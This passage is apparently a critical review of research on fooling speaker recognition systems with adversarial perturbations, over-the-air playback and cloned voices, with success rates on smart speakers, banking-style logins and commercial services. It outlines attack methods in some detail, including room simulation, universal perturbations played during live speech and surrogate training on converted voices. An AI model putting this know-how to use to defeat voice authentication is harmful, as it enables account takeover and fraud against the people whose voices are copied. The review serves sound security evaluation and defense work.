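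*Probing Acoustic Representations for Phonetic Properties* (2020) lists other versions of TIMIT that could be used for a proper attack experiment. One was sent over cellular telephones from a van driving around New England, another was sent over a 3G network, and a third was recorded by a second microphone at the original sessions. Running the same attack on all of them would vary only the channel. LibriSpeech has a partial counterpart in *Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus* (2018), which contains LibriSpeech recordings replayed in real rooms. Distant microphones alone more than doubled a speech recognizer's word error rate, to 19.0%.

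### An attack on telephone speech

In *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*, Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018) attacked verification on NTIMIT and YOHO, two years before the SincNet studies. For YOHO, 138 people read number combinations such as "35-72-41" into a good-quality handset in an office. The system they attacked was a recurrent network that compares a test recording with the average embedding of several enrolment recordings.

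The attack takes a single gradient step. Kreuk and colleagues applied it to the acoustic features, either a mel spectrum or the cepstral coefficients derived from it, and then converted the altered features back into sound. Roughly half of the trials used impostors, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

| Test | Accuracy, clean → attacked | Impostors accepted, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
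| NTIMIT, mel spectrum | 84.3% → 24.4% | 11.0% → 79.2% |
| NTIMIT, cepstral | 82.1% → 10.2% | 1.7% → 82.1% |
| YOHO, mel spectrum | 85.5% → 37.5% | 1.5% → 69.8% |
| YOHO, cepstral | 87.5% → 25.8% | 4.9% → 94.6% |
| Surrogate with other features, both trained on YOHO | 81.0% → 62.3% | 16% → 46% |
| Surrogate with other features, trained on NTIMIT, victim on YOHO | 81.6% → 58.9% | 12% → 46% |

The first four rows are white-box attacks, and they show that a perturbation can work without clean studio speech. Kreuk and colleagues added the perturbation after the speech had been through the telephone line, so these results don't show that a perturbation survives a call. They also didn't attack a TIMIT model, so their study can't show whether telephone speech is easier or harder to attack.

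The models were weak even before the attack. The NTIMIT percentages match 336 trials, 173 of them by impostors. If those counts are right, the cepstral model accepted only 3 impostor trials but rejected 57 of the 163 genuine ones, or 35%, which is too many for a bank to use it. Kreuk and colleagues blame the small amount of training speech, and say they aimed to demonstrate the attack, not to build the best system. The rise from 3 accepted impostor trials to 142 is still striking, because the model had rejected so many trials before the attack.

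The last two rows come closest to testing whether an attack carries over between corpora. In both, the surrogate used the mel spectrum and the victim used cepstral coefficients. The victim accepted 46% of impostors whether the surrogate was trained on the same corpus or a different one. But accuracy would also be near 50% if the recording were damaged badly enough to make the decision random, and the study didn't compare the attack with ordinary noise of the same strength.

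Eight listeners took an ABX test on 50 pairs of recordings and matched 54% correctly. With 400 judgements, the margin of error is at least five points, so they may have been guessing. But both recordings in each pair had been converted from features back to sound, and flaws from this conversion could have hidden the perturbation.

### Microphones, rooms and sessions

TIMIT speakers shared a booth and microphone, so these can't be used to tell speakers apart, though small changes from day to day might be. LibriSpeech readers recorded at home, where microphone hiss or room echo can identify a reader very reliably.

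The SincNet split does little to prevent a model from learning the recording environment instead of the speaker. Ravanelli and Bengio drew training and test speech at random for each LibriSpeech speaker and describe no step to keep chapters apart, so both sets probably contain pieces of the same chapter. They did trim silence from the ends of recordings, and Reynolds recommends removing silence for this reason, but the hiss and echo underneath the speech remain.

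Speaker embeddings contain information about the recording. *An empirical analysis of information encoded in disentangled neural speaker representations* (2020) trained simple classifiers to predict the microphone, the type of noise and the room from an embedding alone. A method designed to remove this information made the microphone and noise harder to predict, but the room remained easy to predict.

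Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Deep Speaker Embeddings for Speaker-related Tasks*, used a similar method on four kinds of embedding. Their best classifier identified the correct recording session out of 232 with 86.2% accuracy. That figure probably overstates how much information about rooms and equipment the embeddings contain, because different sessions usually feature different people, and a classifier could recognize the speaker instead. Accuracy was below 40% when classifiers predicted which of eleven broader categories, such as drama or vlog, a recording belonged to.

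Neither study measured how much a model's decisions depend on this information. Zhao and colleagues warn that two people recorded under similar conditions could cause a false acceptance, a reasonable concern that they didn't test. A direct check on LibriSpeech would take readers who recorded chapters from different books, train on a chapter from one book and test on a chapter from another. If the clean error were much higher than with a random split, it would mean that SincNet had been using more than the voice.

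### The words themselves

LibriSpeech readers usually read different books, so their words can reveal who is speaking. Voice anonymization researchers noticed this when they tried to measure how well software hides a speaker's identity.

Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation*, transcribed each recording with a speech recognizer and converted the text back to speech with a synthesizer. This removes the original pitch, timbre and timing, leaving only the words. They trained an ECAPA-TDNN network on the synthetic speech and measured how well it matched test recordings with the original speakers. They also gave the network only the sequence of speech sounds, with or without their durations. The table gives equal error rates, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. EdAcc is a collection of conversations between people with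 many accents.

| What the network receives | LibriSpeech | EdAcc |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech, full sound | 0.4% | 6.5% |
| Original speech, sounds and durations | 23.7% | 39.0% |
| Original speech, sounds only | 30.4% | 42.1% |
| Synthetic speech, full sound | 34.8% | 45.9% |
| Synthetic speech, sounds only | 32.3% | 48.5% |

On LibriSpeech, the network's error rate was well below 50% using the words alone. The easiest speaker to identify, with an individual error of 7.9%, was reading *The Theory of the Leisure Class*, an 1899 economics book. Speakers tended to be easier to identify when the speech sounds they used occurred unusually often or rarely (correlation 0.59).

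A language model can detect the same clue in plain text. Gaznepoglu, Leschanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Say*, adapted BERT to compare transcripts. Its error averaged 35% but was as low as 2% for some speakers. They traced its decisions to keywords with related meanings, which recur because of how LibriSpeech was put together.

Both results show that the clue exists, but not that a normal speaker model uses it, because these networks had no other information to use. A network with access to the voice would gain much less from learning vocabulary. The size of the network also matters. An ECAPA-TDNN with half as many channels had an error of 48.2% on speech anonymized this way, so it got almost no information about the speaker from the words. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025) acknowledges that the standard attack in its privacy tests doesn't exploit similarities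 in what people say.

Speaker embeddings trained on ordinary speech record some of the wording. Zhao and colleagues used only the speaker embedding to identify, with up to 93.5% accuracy, which of 20 keywords a person had spoken.

SincNet probably gains little from this clue, because its chunks are too short to contain most words and it was trained on so little speech from each reader. The tests with 251 speakers are more exposed to it because they use far more speech per person and longer test recordings. Wording should hardly help on TIMIT, because the compilers chose the sentences and a speaker's training sentences have no particular connection with the test sentences.

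People's wording can also identify them outside audiobooks, although this takes more speech. In *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* (2026), wording became more useful as the number of anonymized recordings per speaker grew. *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio* (2025) examines the same risk in telephone conversations and uses language models to paraphrase what a speaker said.

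### Would these cues make a model easier to fool?

The studies of hidden cues didn't test attacks on the models, so we can only infer whether the cues might make attacks more or less likely to succeed.

Suppose SincNet gives a chunk of Ana's speech a score of 12 for Ana and 9 for Ben, and 3 of Ana's 12 points come from the hiss of her microphone. As long as the test recording has the same hiss, an attacker has to overcome a 3-point lead. If Ana later speaks into a different microphone, she scores 9, level with Ben, and a tiny perturbation can change the decision. If training and test speech came from the same chapters, the published tests would not reveal this weakness and would make the model look more robust than it would be in use.

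But suppose that Ben's microphone also has a distinctive hiss, which adds 3 points to his score. An attacker can add a copy of it to anyone's recording. The hiss is quiet, doesn't depend on the words, and doesn't change the voice, so it would work well as a universal perturbation. The attack then succeeds by imitating Ben's equipment, and its success rate is little evidence of how well the model recognizes voices. Echo would be harder to fake this way because it changes with every word.

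The LibriSpeech model may identify speakers by their rooms and microphones as well as their voices, which could help explain why the universal generator needed louder noise on LibriSpeech than on TIMIT. Other explanations fit equally well. Running the same attack on a random split and on one where no chapter appears in both the training and test data would help distinguish between them.

A faint perturbation leaves the words intact for a listener, so wording should make an attack harder, if it has any effect. But a network may not process the words as a listener would. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) perturbed recordings of 109 English speakers so that a speech recognizer transcribed a chosen phrase, then checked whether speaker models still matched the recordings to the right people.

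When the chosen phrase was "yes", an ECAPA-TDNN model recognized every speaker at a threshold that accepts one impostor in a thousand. For a 19-word sentence, it recognized 44.4% of them. Dar and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the phrases and the sounds in them. But the longer phrases also needed louder noise, which can disrupt speaker recognition on its own. Comparing phrases at the same signal-to-noise ratio would show how much the sounds themselves matter.

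### Who is speaking, and how

Reading aloud makes speaker recognition easier, though it's hard to say by how much. Reynolds' system identified 99.5% of 630 TIMIT speakers from three seconds of speech. On Switchboard it identified 82.8% of 113 speakers, even with six minutes of training speech per person and one minute for each test. Switchboard's telephone audio accounts for some of that gap. Reynolds adds that TIMIT's designers chose sentences with a wide variety of sounds, so three seconds of TIMIT reveal more about a voice than three seconds of ordinary conversation.

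Franzreb and colleagues' results for original speech are consistent with this, with an equal error rate of 0.4% on LibriSpeech and 6.5% on EdAcc. Adding EdAcc's development recordings, about 11 hours of speech, to the training data cut the EdAcc error rate to 3.0%. More than half of the gap was therefore due to a lack of suitable training speech. The rest could come from the accents, conversational style or recording conditions, all of which differ between the two datasets.

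A time gap between enrolment and test need not be as damaging, at least in a controlled setting. Reynolds' system had an equal error rate of 0.51% on YOHO, whose speakers returned over days or months. The office and type of handset stayed the same, the vocabulary was tiny, and each test lasted about 15 seconds.

TIMIT is 70% male, and some results differ by sex. On NTIMIT, Reynolds' system identified 62.5% of test sentences by men and 56.5% of those by women. Only four errors mistook a speaker for someone of the other sex, so women effectively competed with 191 other speakers and men with 437, which should have made the women's test easier. The pattern reversed on Switchboard, at 81.0% for men and 84.3% for women, so it may depend on the recordings. An attack's success rate could also differ by sex, but an average over all of TIMIT's speakers would mostly reflect the men.

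These measurements all concern recognition of ordinary speech. Similar effects on attacks are plausible but mostly unmeasured. White-box attacks are the least likely to depend on speaking style, because the attacker can compute a perturbation for whatever speech the model accepts. Success rates could change much more when an attack must match one particular target or uses a perturbation made on another model.

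There is less evidence about other languages and age groups. Cloned Mandarin voices fooled a verification model in Hong and colleagues' experiments, so the threat from synthetic speech isn't confined to English. TIMIT and LibriSpeech contain only English speech, so tests on them can't show whether perturbations also work in other languages. Children are a particular concern for shared home devices. Their voices are higher and change as they grow, and a model trained on adults may place several children in one family close together. An attacker would then need a smaller change to make one child's voice pass as another's.

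## Tests through loudspeakers and on commercial systems

Almost all the success rates so far come from sending an audio file straight to a model researchers ran themselves. To fool a smart speaker, an attacker has to play the sound in a room, where the perturbation may be lost. Someone attacking a payment app cannot inspect the model and often has to pass other checks too. Researchers have tested both situations, usually with far fewer voices.

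### What a room does to a perturbation

A loudspeaker and a microphone each strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. The room adds echoes, and the microphone also picks up background noise. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *AdvPulse* (2020), a different group from the one behind the SincNet generators, designed their attack to withstand all of these effects. A common approximation is

y = r ∗ (x + δ) + n,

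where x is the speech, δ the perturbation and n the background noise. The impulse response r is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker produced a single click. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which makes each sample of y a weighted sum of the current sample and earlier ones, with r supplying the weights. An echo that travels 3.4 metres farther than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds late, or 160 samples at LibriSpeech's sampling rate.

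Speaker recognition copes with echoes fairly well, partly because developers can add simulated echoes to the training data, as *ClearMask* (2025), a work on protecting voices from deepfakes, notes. Echoes disrupt an attacker's perturbation more easily, because each of its samples is tuned to push the score in one direction at an exact point in the speech. An echo that arrives 160 samples late may push the score the other way.

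Perturbations are also quiet. At FAKEBOB's usual limit of 0.002 per sample, the perturbation is about 31 dB quieter than the speech. If the speech plays at 65 dB, the perturbation is at about 34 dB, roughly the background level of a quiet room.

### Preparing an attack for a room

Convolution is differentiable, so an attacker with the model's parameters can put a simulated room between the perturbation and the model and compute gradients through both. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026), which attacks speech recognition, uses more than 700 simulated rooms. A perturbation that works in that many rooms has a fair chance of working in another one. The researchers varied the positions of the walls, microphone and loudspeaker, and summed the gradients from all the rooms at every step. They applied the same frequency filter twice, once for the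 loudspeaker and once for the microphone, because most commercial devices have fairly similar responses.

Researchers can also measure r in a real room. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Attack on Practical Speaker Verification System Using Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, played a tone that swept through the frequencies, recorded it, and calculated r from the played and recorded signals.

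Accounting for room acoustics doesn't guarantee that an attack will work over the air. *Practical adversarial attacks against speaker recognition systems* (2020) describes an attack that included an estimated room response and was tested on a public collection of 109 speakers. The attack succeeded 98% of the time when the researchers sent files and 50% of the time when they played the audio over the air.

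*AdvPulse*, from the same year, reports an overall success rate of 89.2% against an x-vector model in realistic settings. The attack plays a half-second burst of sound while someone is speaking, and the burst has to work at any moment and on any sentence, which should make it harder to design. But *AdvPulse* accounts for the devices and background noise as well as echoes. It also disguises the burst as an everyday sound, such as birdsong or a car horn, so the burst doesn't need to be nearly inaudible. These differences may explain much of the gap between 50% and 89.2%.

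*Real time universal and robust adversarial attacks* (2020) also models room responses and reports a success rate of over 90% on 109 speakers. However, according to *AdvPulse*, the perturbation has to be mixed into the speech beforehand, so the attack wouldn't work when a person is speaking live.

### FAKEBOB over the air

The abstract of the FAKEBOB paper reports a 99% success rate on both open-source and commercial systems. The commercial figure comes from Talentedsoft, a Chinese service that returned similarity scores. Chen and colleagues enrolled five Mandarin speakers, attacked each with recordings of 20 other people, and succeeded every time, with an average of at most 2,500 queries. The service was accurate on ordinary speech, with error rates of only 0.15%, but it exposed too much information to attackers. Microsoft's Azure returned no scores, so the attack on it had to rely on transfer.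 Success in open-set identification rose only from 26% to 34% when the perturbation was made so loud that the speech had just 1.7 times its power.

For the over-the-air tests, Chen and colleagues made the perturbation stronger, raising the limit on each sample from 0.002 to 0.05. They did not simulate a room because they thought a simulation would depend too much on the device and the background. They played the recordings through a portable loudspeaker to an iPhone one metre away, then sent the phone's recordings to the systems. The i-vector system named or accepted the target in 76% to 100% of cases, depending on the task.

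The next table covers open-set identification by the i-vector system, with five enrolled LibriSpeech speakers. Chen and colleagues also played recordings of the genuine speakers under the same conditions.

| Conditions | Attack success | Genuine speakers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet, up to 1 m | 100% | 0% |
| Quiet, 2 m | 70% | 5% |
| Quiet, 4 m | 40% | 10% |
| Quiet, 8 m | 10% | 32% |
| 1 m, white noise at 45 dB | 75% | 5% |
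| 1 m, white noise at 60 dB | 57% | 30% |
| 1 m, white noise at 65 dB | 20% | 40% |
| 1 m, white noise at 75 dB | 2% | 97% |

Distance and noise weaken the attack faster than they weaken ordinary recognition. The attack's success rate drops most steeply, from 57% to 20%, as noise rises from 60 to 65 dB. The speech played at about 65 dB and the perturbation at about 57 dB, so the attack seems to fail once the noise is clearly louder than the perturbation.

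An older statistical model accepted every attack played through the loudspeaker, but it rejected 62% of genuine recordings played the same way in verification and 65% in open-set identification. Chen and colleagues had designed the attacks to pass the threshold by a wide margin, so they could still pass if playback lowered their scores, while genuine recordings had no such margin.

Chen and colleagues' 70% over-the-air success rate on Azure is for only those recordings that had already worked as files. If 26 in 100 recordings work as files and 70% of those also work over the air, about 18 in 100 work overall.

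The stronger perturbations are also easy to hear. In a second listening test, 108 people judged whether recordings were clean or noisy. They reported noise in 10.7% of cases for ordinary recordings, 20.2% for weak perturbations that didn't survive playback, and 84.8% for perturbations that did. The difference is large, though the last group contained only three recordings, made with a limit of 0.1. The version of FAKEBOB with near-perfect success over the air is therefore not the one with near-silent perturbations.

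### A live speaker and a laptop

Zhang and colleagues tried to defeat a login procedure like those in the Alipay and China Construction Bank apps. As they describe it, the system sends the user a random text to read aloud, then checks whether the sound is a replay, whether the voice matches and whether the words are right. A recording made in advance is likely to fail at least one check, so their attacker reads the text aloud while a laptop plays a universal perturbation.

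They prepared each perturbation for one attacker and one target, using 15 recordings of the attacker and the parameters of the speaker model. They first tested the perturbations on files from the 40 speakers in LibriSpeech's clean test set. Each speaker attacked one target of the same sex and one of the other, using versions of each perturbation made with and without room responses, for a total of 160 attacks. Without room responses, the success rates were 98.7% for same-sex targets and 96.4% for the others, and a speech recognizer's word error rate rose from 13.0% to 19.4% and 21.5%, respectively. Adding room responses left the success rates about the same but greatly increased the word errors.

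Three volunteers carried out only four physical attacks. Two men attacked each other, and a woman attacked both men. Each attacker read 15 new sentences, 1.7 metres from the microphone, in a meeting room whose acoustic response Zhang and colleagues had measured. The 100% success rate in the paper's abstract matches its table for the two attacks between the men.

If both men read every sentence, the 100% success rate means 30 successes out of 30. Even if the readings were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 10%, and results from two men in one room are weak evidence about other people. Unlike many file-based studies, the experiment included a control, random noise with the same maximum size as the perturbation. The noise never fooled the speaker model, so the perturbation wasn't succeeding just by making the voice hard to hear. The word error rate rose only from 11.4% to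 15.0%.

The replay check accepted 67.7% of the physical attack recordings, compared with 37.7% of the recordings from earlier studies. It would still have rejected about a third of the physical attack recordings even if all of them had fooled the speaker model. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the check accepted ordinary live speech, so it isn't clear how much the perturbation contributed to these rejections.

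### A larger over-the-air dataset

In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) present AdvSV 2.0, a dataset of about 630,000 attacked recordings totalling 800 hours. The original speech comes from 5,669 speakers in Libri-Light, a much larger audiobook collection than LibriSpeech. They played the recordings through three loudspeakers, priced from $50 to $300, and recorded them on three phones 30 centimetres away in a soundproof studio. There was little echo or noise, so the losses come mostly from the devices.

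The researchers ran only targeted attacks on verification and limited the change in each sample to 0.01, a fifth of FAKEBOB's limit for playback. They also trained a network to predict how a recording would sound after passing through a particular loudspeaker and phone, and used it to prepare some of the attacks.

| Perturbations made on | Model attacked | As files | After playback | After playback, prepared with the simulator |
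|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet3 | RawNet3 | 100% | 33.5% | 66.9% |
| Three other models | RawNet3 | 88.9% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | ECAPA-TDNN | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three other models | ECAPA-TDNN | 70.3% | 57.8% | 75.8% |

Wang, Lei and colleagues attribute RawNet3's large drop to its learning features from the raw waveform, while the other three models use standard spectral features that are less sensitive to this kind of distortion. SincNet also takes the raw waveform, so perturbations made for it might lose much of their effect when played in a room, but Li and colleagues tested their two SincNet generators only on audio files.

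The second row of the table suggests another explanation, which is the rule for when each attack stops. After playback, perturbations made on three other models fooled RawNet3 more than twice as often as perturbations made on RawNet3 itself. If the only problem were RawNet3's sensitivity to distortion, both kinds should have become less effective. But the single-model attack stops as soon as the score passes the threshold, so a small loss during playback can undo it. The attack on three models continues until it has fooled all of them, which probably carries it further past RawNet3's threshold. Running the single-model attack for the same number of steps on every recording would show how much the stopping rule matters.

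The simulator results favour the attacker, who knows which loudspeaker and phone are in use. An attacker who didn't know the phone, or who had to play the sound from across a furnished room, would probably do worse.

### Smart speakers

An attacker usually can't get scores from a smart speaker, and thousands of spoken attempts would be slow and conspicuous. Duan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples*, assume an attacker who never queries the device and has only eight seconds of the target's speech. The attacker uses voice conversion to generate many sentences in a similar voice from this sample, trains surrogate models on this "parrot speech", and computes an attack against those models. The attack adds a mixture of pitch-shifted environmental sounds, such as running water, rather than noise.

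In tests on audio files, the success rate ranged from 45.8% to 80.8%, depending on the model, the task and whether the original speaker and the target were the same sex. The targets were six people from LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb1. The task made the largest difference. Success rates were at least 66.7% for closed-set identification and at most 57.5% for open-set identification and verification.

For the smart devices, Duan and colleagues played each attack from half a metre away.

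| Device and task | Speaker and target of the same sex | Of different sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Echo, open-set identification | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Amazon Echo, verification | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Google Home, verification | 5 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Apple HomePod, verification | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| **Total** | **28 of 48 (58.3%)** | **23 of 48 (47.9%)** |

These averages are close to the file results for the same two tasks, about 55% and 48%. But the models and target voices were different, so playback may still have lowered the success rates.

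The enrolled voices also came from Google's text-to-speech service, not from people. Synthetic voices may vary less between sentences than real ones, which could make them easier to copy from eight seconds of speech. This lower variation could also have affected how close a match the devices required. The attack worked on files with real targets, so it would plausibly work on real users of these devices, but this experiment didn't test that.

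Duan and colleagues' comparison with older attacks is more informative because they tested all the attacks on the same devices and voices. FAKEBOB succeeded in 3 of 96 attempts, probably because it depends on scores that the devices don't output. QFA2SR, a 2023 attack designed to work without queries, had success rates of 31.3% and 22.9%. When Duan and colleagues removed parrot training from their own attack, its average success rate fell from 53.1% to 31.3%. It fell to 29.2% when they used ordinary noise instead of environmental sounds.

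### Cloned voices against services

In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues tested synthetic speech on the open-source recognition model Resemblyzer and three commercial systems. They used two public speech generators and at most five minutes of speech from each target. The better generator, SV2TTS, fooled Resemblyzer every time when imitating 20 LibriSpeech speakers, but only 50.5% of the time with speakers from VCTK, the collection of read English that Yuan and Duan also used. Against Azure, one of the commercial systems, it succeeded 21.5% of the time with LibriSpeech speakers and 29.5% with VCTK speakers.

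The 100% success rate against Resemblyzer is probably a special case. Wenger and colleagues point out that SV2TTS contains a speaker model trained with the same loss function as Resemblyzer. Both had also trained on other LibriSpeech speakers, so SV2TTS was in effect producing what Resemblyzer had learned to measure. Azure's 21.5% is a better guide to how often the same cloned voices could fool an unrelated system at the time.

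Success on Azure varied greatly between targets. Among the VCTK speakers, cloned women's voices passed 47.3% of the time and men's 7.8%, although Azure recognized everyone's real voice perfectly. In a separate collection of accented speech, cloned voices passed 15.0% of the time for native English speakers and 7.5% for others. An average over one corpus is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a particular customer.

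Fourteen volunteers played clones of their own voices to their WeChat and Amazon Alexa accounts. WeChat asks for the same eight-digit number at every login, and the volunteers had given theirs to the researchers. Nine of the 14 got in with at least one of six cloned recordings. On average, 1.33 of the six recordings worked per person, a success rate of about 22%.

Alexa responded to 62.2% of cloned commands as it would to the real user. But in a few tests it also gave someone's data to a person with a different voice, so the cloning may have contributed little to some of these successes. The command that tests recognition most directly, which asks Alexa who is speaking, worked for 35.7% of the cloned voices. Playing other people's voices for all seven commands would have given a baseline.

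### Cloned voices against people

A perturbation usually leaves the original speaker's voice recognizable to a listener, while a cloned voice can deceive people as well as machines. Wenger and colleagues asked 200 people whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker. When one recording was real and the other cloned, participants answered "no" half the time for unfamiliar voices, "not sure" 33% of the time and "yes" 17% of the time. For Donald Trump and Michelle Obama, they answered "no" 80% of the time.

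Listeners' trust in a cloned voice also depended on context. In a second study, 14 computer science students each joined a video call with two interviewers whose cameras were off. One interviewer spoke only through recordings of a cloned voice. All 14 students visited a website and gave their student ID number when the cloned voice asked them to. Ten had heard beforehand that this interviewer was ill. The other four said afterwards that the voice had seemed odd, but none objected during the call. The students were from the interviewers' department, and several gave this as a reason for trusting them, so they might have responded differently to a stranger.

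In some of the best-known deepfake frauds, the criminals deceived a person. Kamel and colleagues, whose survey covers research up to March 2026, describe a 2019 case in which criminals used a clone of an executive's voice to persuade an energy company to transfer €220,000. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of several executives. Kamel and colleagues present both cases as evidence that weaknesses in voice authentication are no longer theoretical, but the accounts mention no speaker recognition system.

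### What services add around the model

A service can make an attack harder without changing its speaker model. Requiring users to read a random text aloud stops most replays, but it does much less against text-to-speech, which can produce any words within seconds, or against a live attacker who uses a universal perturbation. A replay or liveness check looks for signs that the sound came from a loudspeaker. It can also catch cloned speech if the attacker has to play it aloud.

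These checks also reject genuine users. Wang, Lei and colleagues' best detector of perturbed speech had an equal error rate of 11.2%. At that setting, it wrongly flagged 2.6% of genuine audiobook recordings and 19.9% of genuine VoxCeleb recordings, which were made in noisier, more varied conditions. A bank could hardly reject one customer in five, but making the detector less sensitive would let more attacks through.

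Limiting login attempts is a simpler defense. WeChat allowed six voice logins a day before requiring a password. In Wenger and colleagues' tests on Azure, about 25% of the cloned recordings of LibriSpeech and VCTK speakers passed. If every recording had the same independent chance of passing, at least one of ten attempts would succeed for about 95% of targets. The actual figure was 62.5%, because some voices passed often and others never did. Locking the account after two or three failures would protect many people whose cloned voices pass only occasionally, but not those whose cloned voices pass on the first try.

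Kamel and colleagues describe voice authentication as increasingly part of multi-factor systems, in which a cloned voice isn't enough without, for example, the customer's phone or password. The success rates in these experiments measure only the voice step. When Duan and colleagues reported their results, Google confirmed a voice mismatch problem but closed the case because the attack also requires someone to add a malicious device.

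### When the model is hidden

Researchers who attack a commercial system often can't tell which part of it stopped them. Azure's verification service accepted only one of Chen and colleagues' 200 recordings, a success rate of 0.5% for an attacker. They report 10% because they exclude the 190 recordings that the service refused as too noisy. The 10% estimates how vulnerable the speaker model would be without the noise check, but with only ten recordings the true value could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Chen and colleagues inferred the noise check from the error message and from the refused recordings, which were noisier on average, but they couldn't confirm it.

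The threshold is usually hidden as well, so researchers must estimate by trial how many ordinary impostors would pass. Chen and colleagues found no false acceptances on Azure's identification service, but they tested it with only 20 recordings from four people, so the true rate could have been several percent.

A company can change its model, threshold or checks without announcing it. Wenger et al. and Duan et al. reported their attacks to the companies, which gave them a reason to make such changes. The Azure results from 2019 and 2021 came from different attacks on different versions of the service, so they can't show whether it became more or less secure. An outside researcher can still download SincNet and repeat an attack from 2020, but can't obtain the Azure or Alexa model of that year.

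Newer research shows a general pattern but gives no current success rate for any particular service. Kamel and colleagues conclude that perturbations work well when the attacker has full access to the model but often fail over the air, while cloned voices need no such access and routinely fool both machines and people. The AdvSV 2.0 results partly contradict this, since perturbations made on ECAPA-TDNN still worked every time after playback. However, the attacker in that test had the model's parameters, and the recordings were played at 30 centimetres in a silent studio. No commercial service in these studies gave attackers that much access to its model.
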